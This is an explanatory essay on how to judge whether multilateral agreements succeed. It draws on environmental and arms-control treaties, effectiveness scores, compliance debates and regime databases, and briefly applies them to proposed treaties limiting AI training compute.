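# Judging Whether a Multilateral Agreement Will Succeed: Evidence from Environmental and Arms-Control Treaties, and What It Implies for Computing

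## Multilateral agreements and the conditions proposed for their success

A multilateral agreement is a commitment among three or more states on a matter that none of them can settle alone. States have made such agreements about warships, whales, poison gas, landmines and the chemicals in refrigerators, with uneven results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 largely ended the production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which many of the same governments negotiated to cut greenhouse gases, achieved much less. Diplomats and political scientists have long tried to predict whether a proposed agreement will succeed. Their answers are now relevant to a proposed treaty to limit the computing power used for advanced AI.

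### How an agreement comes to bind

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), itself a treaty, sets the default rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever title the parties give it. A "protocol" can therefore be as binding as a "convention".

Negotiators first finalize a text and adopt it, either with the consent of every state that helped draft it or, at a conference, by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Governments then sign the treaty, but signing most multilateral treaties does not yet bind a state to their terms, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*. A signatory's only duty at this stage is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

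A state becomes bound by a treaty it has signed through ratification. The term covers both approval at home, often by a legislature, and the deposit of a formal document with the treaty's custodian. Only the deposit creates a commitment to other states. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign and never ratify. The ratification gap is the share of signatories that have not ratified. A state that did not sign can accede later, in a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

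A treaty's drafters choose the conditions under which it enters into force. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications, from any states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states on a list, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

A treaty in force binds only its parties and any outside states that consent to duties under it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so parties to the same treaty can end up under different rules. The law offers little recourse against a violator. After a serious breach, the other parties may unanimously suspend or end the treaty, and a party especially harmed by the breach may suspend it between itself and the offender. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose history of weapons bans appears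 in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, concludes that the treaty text itself deters no one and that states in wartime hold back when they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

A regime, meaning the rules, meetings and bodies that deal with one problem, usually grows around a lasting agreement. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the standard academic definition, which also includes the principles and norms behind the rules. He distinguished regimes from one-off bargains that shift with every change in power. In a survey of the research, Levy, Young and Zürn found that nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement.

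A regime can weaken while its treaty remains in force. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the parties hold periodic conferences to review how the treaty is working. The May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, pointed out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed over a single regional issue, though the treaty stayed in force throughout. Some sceptics think regimes in general are fragile. Susan Strange, writing in the volume that Krasner introduced, argued that they are "only too easily upset" once bargaining power or the perceived national interest changes.

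### Two situations that agreements try to change

Suppose ten states share a polluted sea. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 4, and each cut gives every state, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. The table shows the result for one state. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | The nine others cut | The nine others do not |
|---|---|---|
| This state cuts | 6 | −3 |
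| This state does not cut | 9 | 0 |

If all ten states cut, each gains 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. A state that does not cut while the other nine do gains 9 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 3 if it does not cut. Since all ten face the same incentive, none cuts and all end at 0. A state that benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden is free riding. Game theorists call the pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers on environmental treaties call a problem with this structure malign. In a benign problem, no party gains by breaking the rules while others keep them.

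An arms race can have a different structure, in which two rivals both prefer a limit on some weapon, but each would be in grave danger if it kept the limit while the other armed in secret.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival arms in secret |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps the limit | 3 | −10 |
| This state arms | 2 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides here, so neither wants to arm if it is sure the other will keep the limit. But either may arm if it doubts the other's honesty. If a state puts the probability that its rival is honest at *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from keeping the limit and 2*p* from arming. Keeping the limit has the higher payoff only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a government that is 85% sure of its rival will still arm.

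If inspectors would notice a breakout (a secret or sudden return to the forbidden activity) early enough for the other side to respond, and this cut the loss from 10 to 1, the required confidence would fall to 50%. The agreement would be far easier to keep, even though the rival would be no more trustworthy.

In real arms races, states arm partly because they fear the rival will arm and partly because they are tempted to gain an advantage. If arming alone were worth 5 in the second table, arming would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and confidence in the rival's honesty would not help. Cooperation is even harder when a state cares only about its lead over a rival, because it cannot gain from mutual restraint at all. Krasner cites this as a reason regimes are rarer in security than in economics.

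Environmental problems do not always fit their table either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 2007 essay that AI Safety Fundamentals also excerpts, compared Montreal with Kyoto as the United States saw them and found that neither was a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would have left the United States better off even if no other country had joined. By its own estimate, cutting greenhouse gases as Kyoto required would have left it worse off even if every other party had complied. In the ten-state example, the first case is like raising the benefit a state draws from its own cut from 1 to 5, above the cost of 4, and the second is like raising the cost to 12, so that universal compliance leaves the state at −2. If Sunstein is right, much of the difference between the widely admired Montreal treaty and the widely criticised Kyoto one existed before either was drafted.

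### Three proposed conditions, and their rivals

Three conditions come up again and again in explanations of why agreements succeed. All three are plausible, and each has awkward cases against it.

One proposed condition is that the parties clearly perceive the same threat. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the strong claim that countries with clear and largely shared goals produce strong treaties, and that the exact rules are secondary. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental agreements by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, supports a milder version. States that share a high level of concern accept more ambitious rules, while weak or contested concern produces weaker rules and more loopholes. The failure to bring atomic energy under international control is evidence against the strong version. In 1946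 many people inside and outside government expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and a radical American plan for international control won serious official support, but it never took effect.

The second condition is the number of decisive actors, meaning states or firms whose refusal alone would defeat the agreement's purpose. Scharre thinks arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two great powers had to agree, and Mitchell and colleagues likewise find that problems among few states are easier to resolve than global ones. A treaty can have well over a hundred signatories and still lack the three decisive actors it needs.

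The third condition is an exit that a government can use without humiliation. This may be a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period; an escape clause, which lets it relax one obligation and remain a member; or a face-saving formula, which lets it give way without appearing beaten. The argument for exits is that governments will promise more if they are not trapped, while the argument against is that they will leave when restraint begins to matter. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all quit the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the last of them on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this.

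Other explanations may do as well or better. The least flattering is that states gave up little by showing restraint. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep shallow promises because these require little change, and break deep ones when keeping them becomes burdensome. Scharre reaches a similar view in his work on weapons, where he finds that governments want to know they are not giving up one that could win a war.

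Payments and penalties are another proposed condition for success. The 1911 fur seal treaty worked because Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their harvests. Such a side payment, which can be money, technology or another benefit given in return for joining or complying, directly changes what a state gains by doing so. In the ten-state example, a reward of more than 3 for cutting, or a penalty of more than 3 for failing to cut, would make cutting the better choice for each state.

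Another condition is the ability to check compliance, which was so important in the second table. Scharre doubts that formal inspection is always necessary, since some weapons are hard to hide, but holds that each side must somehow be able to see what the other is doing. Support at home matters too, because a government that cannot get a treaty through its own legislature can sign it but not ratify it. Sunstein attributes American enthusiasm for the Montreal Protocol to a purely domestic comparison of costs and benefits.

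These explanations are hard to separate because the favourable conditions tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a frightening threat from chemicals that had few producers and affordable substitutes, and it provided money for poorer countries. Its success fits nearly every theory, so failures and mixed cases are more useful for deciding among them.

### The main cases

| Agreement | What it restricted | How it fared |
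|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers | Slowed the naval race; Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to states without them | Nine nuclear states today, three of which armed after it took force in 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Nearly universal, without inspections; the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |
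| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | Held for three decades; the United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | Both sides destroyed theirs under inspection; collapsed in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and using ozone-depleting chemicals | Largely ended both |
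| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria used such weapons after joining |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised states | Modest effect; the United States never ratified |
| Mine ban, or Ottawa Treaty (1997) | Using, stockpiling, making and transferring anti-personnel mines | 122 states signed within two days; five have since left |

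Verdicts like these depend on when they are made. In 2018, Scharre counted both the medium-range missile treaty and the mine ban as successes, but the missile treaty ended a year later and the mine ban is now losing members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and attributes this to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Some of the heaviest users, including Russia, never joined the ban, so the toll is a poor measure of how its members behaved.

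It is just as hard to tell whether an agreement caused a good outcome. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge, while only nine have one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain that restraint, but American security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions may also explain it. An agreement's effectiveness is therefore how far it moved the outcome from what would have happened without it towards the best the parties could have reached together.

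### Why computing has entered the discussion

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Some researchers want to limit it by treaty because they fear superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, and believe that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on one such treaty, argues for a global agreement because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Compute is an attractive target because the largest training runs need a great deal of it, and because chips and power lines, unlike ideas, are physical objects that inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group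 of countries in capping the computation used to train AI models and banning some research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a dispute over whether arms control is a sound guide for AI. One camp finds the nuclear analogy an important aid, while another thinks it distracts from what is new about AI. The dispute comes at a time when several nuclear treaties have collapsed.

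### The order of the judgement

For any proposed agreement, on computing or anything else, a negotiator or analyst can take the questions in this order:

1. What would count as success, compared with having no agreement?
2. How hard is the problem: does each party gain by cheating while others comply?
3. Do the parties see the same threat?
4. Whose refusal alone would defeat the purpose?
5. What does restraint cost each party, and who at home will resist it?
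6. How would the others notice cheating, and would they notice in time to respond?
7. How can a party leave, pause or back down without wrecking the agreement?

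## Deciding what counts as success

Two people can agree on every fact about a treaty and still disagree about whether it worked, because each has a different yardstick in mind. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, thinks that some of the quarrels among scholars come down to this. Five yardsticks are common:

1. Conclusion. Did enough states ratify the agreement for it to enter into force?
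2. Compliance. Do the parties keep its rules?
3. Changed behaviour. Do states and firms act differently from how they would have acted without it?
4. Problem-solving. Has the harm that led to the agreement shrunk?
5. Durability. Does the agreement keep working for as long as the problem lasts?

A treaty can do well on one of these and badly on another. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the parties to the international whaling convention fully obeyed the quotas their commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Soviet fleets were later found to have hidden large catches, so compliance was far from full, but quotas that high would have failed even if everyone had kept to them. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles changed behaviour a great deal but did not last. The United States withdrew after Russia violated it, according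 to HCSS (2024), a think tank in The Hague.

Whether an environmental regime is judged a success depends on when it is assessed, as was true of the missile treaty and the mine ban. According to Young, the North Pacific fur seal regime succeeded for a time and then declined, while the European regime on air pollution started slowly and grew more effective.

### A score for effectiveness

In 2000 Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, expressed effectiveness, in the sense defined earlier, as a single score:

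E = (actual outcome − outcome without the agreement) ÷ (best joint outcome − outcome without the agreement)

A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything the parties could have achieved together. In the polluted-sea example above, no state cuts pollution without an agreement and all ten cut it in the best joint outcome, so a treaty that got six to cut would score 0.6.

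Suppose a group of countries emits 40 units of a pollutant under an agreement. Analysts estimate that it would have emitted 100 units without the agreement, and that 10 units would be best for the group as a whole. The agreement has then achieved 60 of a possible 90 units of reduction, so E is 0.67. But if cleaner technology was spreading anyway and would have brought emissions down to 50 by itself, the agreement has achieved only 10 of a possible 40 units, and E is 0.25. If the countries would have reached 40 without the agreement, E is zero. Actual emissions are the same in all three cases. E changes only because the no-agreement counterfactual changes. This is the estimate of what states would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe. In this example, the estimate of the best joint outcome affects E less. Changing it from 10 to 0 lowers the first score only from 0.67 to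 0.60.

Helm and Sprinz reject using emissions from before the treaty as the baseline, even though it would avoid the guesswork. Countries cut pollution for many reasons, including better technology, voters who care more about the environment and, in Eastern Europe after 1989, economic collapse. Helm and Sprinz also reject the treaty's own target as a measure of the best outcome, because the governments that have to meet the target also choose it and could get the highest score by meeting a weak one.

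Young criticised the score in 2001, and Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied two years later in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. Part of the dispute is about the baseline, the outcome without an agreement. Helm and Sprinz define it as a Nash equilibrium, where no state can do better by changing only its own conduct. Some problems have several such equilibria, and theory cannot always determine which one would have come about. Hovi and colleagues concede this. Young also complained that the baseline leaves no room for cooperation without a treaty, which would overstate every treaty's effect. Hovi and colleagues dispute this because the baseline figures actually used came from experts who knew how far states were already cooperating.

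The best joint outcome is just as debatable. An economist would stop cutting pollution when removing the next tonne would cost more than the damage it does, while someone else might insist on cutting until nature suffers no significant harm. The score does not reflect who pays. It also leaves out side effects, so an agreement that did more harm than good overall could in principle score well, which Young found "disturbing". What governments learn about a problem does not raise the score until it changes what they do.

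Hovi and colleagues accept that the optimum is contested and suggest that critics can put a different standard into the same formula. They defend the guesswork by quoting the philosopher Jon Elster, "you can't beat something with nothing," and add that rough baselines can still show whether one set of rules works better than another, provided the errors are about the same size in both cases. This is a fair defence when comparing many agreements, but it is of little help to a government that wants to assess just one.

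### What a good compliance record shows

Compliance is much easier to observe than effectiveness, so analysts often use it as a substitute. Simmons notes in a review of the research that even some leading realists, who hold that states follow power and interest before law, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. Scholars disagree, however, about what that proves.

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify how often states comply. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, and give three reasons why it is plausible. Following an existing rule takes a busy government less effort than recalculating its interests every time. Long negotiations let each affected ministry shape the text, so the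 final treaty fits the state's interests fairly well. Officials also feel bound by law and expect others to feel the same. For example, if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded with some military or political move, but building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have badly damaged the whole relationship.

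On this view, most lapses are not deliberate. Some come from ambiguous terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some up to 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably near enough. Others happen because governments lack the capacity to comply. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions by 30% means regulating power stations and drivers, which takes laws, expertise and money. Social and economic change also takes time. Chayes and Chayes conclude that parties should aim for an "acceptable" level of compliance, manage lapses with technical help, clearer rules and openness, and rarely resort to punishment.

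After the United States did not object to the early radar sites in their example, the Soviet Union went on to build a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes themselves call it the only alleged Soviet violation that was not open to debate, and some observers thought that American silence had encouraged it.

In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that violations are infrequent but question the inference drawn from this. They describe a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they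 seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to see broken. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that the rules required little. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the process that determines which cases are available for study also influences the result.

To compare treaties fairly, an analyst has to allow for what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, each country gains from mutual cuts but gains more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, the injured country needs to retaliate for only two periods. Even with permanent retaliation, the deepest cut the two can sustain is about 37%. The numbers depend on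 the model's assumptions, but if the pattern holds, good compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence that deep ones will survive without penalties.

They point to arms control, where many of the well-kept agreements were shallow. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more, and its parties violated it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced.

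The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes take this as a sign that wilful violation is rare, but it is equally good evidence that most commitments were never very inconvenient.

Where rules have become stricter over time, Downs and colleagues find that enforcement usually grew with them. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain any tanker without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, but the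 new rule was also much easier to check, and we cannot separate the two causes using a single case. They have shown that good compliance proves less than it seems to, but not how much enforcement a deep agreement needs. They also admit that their measure of depth, which relies on the situation or trend at the time of signing, is crude.

Sceptics of arms control argue that it succeeds only where it is least needed. Rivals that are still hostile sign limits that require them to give up nothing, and they make deep cuts only after the hostility has faded. The treaties that made big reductions in the late 1980s and early 1990s seem to fit this pattern. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because their depth is judged against the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's success by comparing Germany's conduct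 during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards.

The sceptics are partly right, but they are judging with hindsight. Washington and Moscow signed the medium-range missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and neither government could count on its dissolution. A shallow treaty can also become deeper with age. If two states promise not to build something that neither currently wants, the promise doesn't constrain them at first, but it may start to when a new government or a new technology gives them a reason to build it. An estimate of depth made at signing would miss this.

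### Estimating what states would have done anyway

All of this turns on the counterfactual, and researchers have tried several ways of estimating it.

Economists questioned the early effect of the Montreal Protocol, usually the first treaty anyone cites as a success. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in 1994 that the protocol's first cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, codified reductions that polluters were "voluntarily prepared to accomplish". Scott Barrett found in the same year that the protocol may not have raised global benefits much above what states would have achieved on their own. Downs and colleagues, who quote both, add that most of the cuts came before ratification. This fits Sunstein's point that the United States stood to gain from cutting alone.

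The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since firms that see a treaty coming may act before it binds them. The studies also cover only the opening years. Governments strengthened the controls in 1990, and Young says the ozone regime has gone "from strength to strength". The regime as a whole could therefore score high even if the early cuts score near zero.

Helm and Sprinz quantified the success of two European agreements on acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required parties to hold nitrogen oxide emissions at or below 1987 levels by the end of 1994. For sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities, and asked how far emissions would have fallen without the regime. An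 experienced specialist answered the same questions for every country, and where the answers differed, Helm and Sprinz took the average. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's answers.

From what each government would have done on its own, they then inferred roughly how much it was willing to pay to avoid damage at home. They combined that figure with data on the cost of cleaner technology and on how winds carry pollution across borders to calculate which cuts would have been cheapest for Europe as a whole, counting damage to neighbours.

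| | Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the protocol | 30% cut | No increase |
| Estimated cut without the regime | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Best joint outcome | 62% | 21% |
| Effectiveness score | 0.39 | 0.31 |

(The percentages are rounded, so they give slightly different quotients.) According to these estimates, Europe as a whole would have beaten the sulphur target by 11 percentage points without the regime. An analyst who checked only whether emissions had fallen by 30% would have called the regime a success but learned almost nothing about its effect. The regime does seem to have added 8 points to the cut, somewhat more than a third of the further reduction available.

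Countries varied widely around the average. Britain, which did not sign the sulphur protocol, cut emissions by 35% when the joint optimum required 71%, and scored 0.14. Sweden cut slightly more than the joint optimum required, perhaps because it could hardly demand sacrifices from others while doing little itself.

These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises with the square of the pollution above a safe threshold. If damage instead rises in proportion to that excess, the scores drop to 0.24 and 0.11. The best joint outcome is also derived from the experts' answers, so a mistake about the counterfactual distorts both ends of the scale. Where the two ends are close together, the score becomes almost meaningless. For Italy's nitrogen oxides, the estimated gap between no regime and a perfect one was about one percentage point,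 so a one-point error in measured emissions would move the score by more than the full range from 0 to 1.

Researchers on the Non-Proliferation Treaty have relied more on statistics than on interviews, and they have reached less agreement. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2021 commentary from a Washington think tank, reports a tally of thirteen quantitative studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought the bomb, and their programmes were secret, so a study's result can change if researchers date the start of one or two programmes differently.

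Better records would not remove the main difficulty, which is that countries choose whether to join. Some joined because they had never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In still others, a later government regretted the commitment but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. Only the first group would have gone without nuclear weapons if there had been no treaty, but all three look the same in the data, and a government with nuclear ambitions has good reason to hide them. As CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out, only North Korea left in the first fifty years, and no country has managed to build a weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This impressive record does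 not settle whether the treaty kept countries from getting nuclear weapons, because a treaty joined mostly by countries with no interest in them would have much the same record.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to overcome this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, then paired similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about five-sixths lower. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far and notes that any hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse it. A hidden factor is to be expected, though, because the matching cannot account for what matters most, which is how much a government secretly wants the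 bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu compare members with non-members in a world that has the treaty, so their result doesn't directly show what would have happened without it. Some present members might have armed because their neighbours did, in which case the comparison understates the treaty's effect. It overstates the effect if the great powers would have held the same countries back anyway with sanctions and security guarantees. The study is good evidence that membership is associated with restraint even among similar countries, and it makes a substantial effect more likely than not, but it doesn't show how many nuclear states there would be today without the treaty.

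### Famous successes and convenient yardsticks

People who try to learn from past treaties tend to begin with the celebrated ones. Young lists the regimes for the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine among those widely considered successful, and the regimes for desertification and some regional fisheries among the failures, which usually get less study. If an analyst finds that ten famous successes all paid poorer members to join, that means little until the analyst has checked whether the failures did too. Negotiations that collapsed before producing a text are even easier to overlook, although a government about to start negotiating would most want to know about them.

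Adding failures to the sample does not fully cure the problem. As Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, argues, states design their treaties to suit the problem, so the design can get credit for what was really an easy task. A limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas millions of people could smuggle endangered species. The difference made the ozone rules easier to enforce, and it also influenced the monitoring and penalties that states wrote into each treaty. Mitchell's remedy is to compare agreements on closely similar problems, such as the various high-seas tuna fisheries, and see whether differences in design still matter. (The large datasets, which cover many kinds of problem at once, have to deal with the same difficulty.)

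The other common error is to choose the measure of success after seeing the result. Many observers admired the plan to clean up the Mediterranean as proof that shared scientific expertise can bring hostile governments together. Downs and colleagues call it an embarrassing failure, because the governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and the pollution grew worse. Each verdict is correct by its own measure, but an admirer who switched from measuring pollution to measuring consensus after seeing the pollution figures would be making excuses.

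Mitchell would set the standard according to the problem. It is reasonable to expect a ban where affordable substitutes exist, but where they do not, slowing the growth of a harmful activity may be a real achievement. A government can choose its standard before it signs, and can write down the quantity it will track, the date on which it will judge, the path it expects without the agreement and the result it would call a failure. The expected path will need correcting, as nobody forecasting sulphur emissions in 1985 could have foreseen the collapse of Eastern Europe's economies. Helm and Sprinz suggest revising such baselines afterwards with the actual figures for population and economic growth, which is sensible as long as the revisions include only changes that the agreement did not itself cause.

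## What comparisons of many agreements show about hard and easy problems

Studying one treaty, however carefully, cannot reveal which of its features made the difference. Political scientists have tried to find out by scoring many regimes on the same questions and looking for patterns. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published one such study, the Oslo-Seattle project, in 2002. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published another in 2006, using their International Regimes Database. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young then ran similar tests on both datasets in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011).

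### Scoring how hard a problem is

Few problems are wholly benign or wholly malign, with every party tempted to break the rules, so the researchers used scales. In the Oslo-Seattle project, a coder judged how the parties saw the problem, from 1 for predominantly benign to 4 for strongly malign. For problems that scored 3 or 4, Breitmeier and colleagues also considered whether the problem was complicated by unequal positions among the parties or by the same states opposing each other on one issue after another.

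Suppose six countries fish the same sea, and each would profit from overfishing while the others held back. A coder would score this problem near 4. It would count as even more malign if one country's fleet took most of the catch while its neighbours bore most of the loss, or if the same countries were also quarrelling over their borders. An agreement on which radio frequency ships should use for distress calls would score 1, because no country gains by listening on a different one.

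Coders score uncertainty separately, by asking how well the parties understood the problem. The six countries might know exactly how many fish remain and still be tempted to cheat, or they might all be willing to cut their catch but not know why the stock is shrinking.

The remaining factor is problem-solving capacity. A regime has more of it when its members can decide by majority vote and have an active secretariat, when the parties pressing for stronger rules (pushers) are more powerful than those resisting them (laggards), and when skilled individuals are willing to lead.

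| | Oslo-Seattle project | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Units for analysis | 37 usable cases | 172 codings |
| Malignancy | How malign the parties thought the problem, adjusted for unequal positions and repeated divisions | Incentive to disobey the rules, plus incompatibility of interests |
| Average malignancy, from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Pushers have the advantage in power | 42% | 70% |
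| Main outcomes | Changed behaviour; progress towards the best joint outcome | Compliance; change in the problem; each multiplied by a score for the regime's causal role |

The Oslo-Seattle team split 14 regimes into components and periods to get 37 cases. Twelve of the 14 are environmental, and the other two deal with satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. The database covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 parts. Two experts scored each of 80 parts and one expert scored each of the other 12, which makes 172 codings. Because two codings of the same part describe the same regime, any test that counts all the codings separately makes the results look firmer than they are. At least five regimes, including those for ozone, whaling and trade in endangered species, appear in both projects, so agreement between the projects is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate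 samples would be.

### From 19 to 1 down to 1 to 8

Young reports that half of the Oslo-Seattle cases produced changes in behaviour and 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. In the database, the regime had a significant or very strong influence in 52% of the instances where a problem had improved.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Underdal calculated from the Oslo-Seattle data that when a high-capacity regime deals with a fairly well-understood problem that is not malign, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour are 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. When a low-capacity regime faces a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%.

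Malignancy, uncertainty and capacity all change between the good case and the bad one, so a negotiator cannot use the gap between these figures to estimate what a better secretariat alone would achieve. Success here also means changed behaviour, which may not solve the problem.

The sample is also tiny. Three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations, so the 37 cases average fewer than five per combination. When Breitmeier and colleagues later analysed only the non-malign Oslo-Seattle cases, they had 12, but a success rate of exactly 95% requires at least 20 cases, with 19 successes and one failure. The odds are therefore presumably estimates from a statistical model. An analyst can take them to mean "very likely" and "unlikely", but should not put 95% into a forecast.

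### Malignancy does most harm when nobody understands the problem

The Oslo-Seattle team expected regimes to fail on malign problems, and was somewhat surprised to find that malignancy alone was not critical. Breitmeier and colleagues measured how strongly each factor correlated with success, on a scale from −1 to 1, while controlling for one other factor at a time. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the average correlation with changed behaviour was −0.36 for uncertainty but only −0.11 for malignancy. In the database, malignancy was more strongly correlated with compliance, at −0.27, close to the −0.30 for uncertainty.

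In the Oslo-Seattle data, a malign problem that is also poorly understood fares much worse than the separate effects would suggest. Breitmeier and colleagues call this combination "lethal" for problem-solving. In the database, they found a similar but weaker interaction for change in the problem, and none for compliance. The fishing example suggests a reason. If nobody can show how much damage each fleet does, a government that would rather not cut its catch has a respectable excuse, and its neighbours cannot tell whether the stock is falling because of cheating or a bad season.

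A malign problem is therefore not hopeless. Young thinks the design of a regime often matters more than whether the problem is malign or benign. For instance, states that are generally friendly with one another have done badly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while the leading states created a successful regime for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War.

But both projects leave out negotiations that never produced a regime. If negotiations over the most malign problems tend to fail this way, the data understate how much malignancy reduces the chance of success, and a government deciding whether to open negotiations should be more pessimistic than these correlations imply.

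### Knowledge appears in nearly every route to success

Breitmeier and colleagues also used qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher reduces each factor to yes or no, lists the combinations that occur, and keeps those that regularly accompany a good or bad result. This method suits treaties because a factor may help only when certain others are present.

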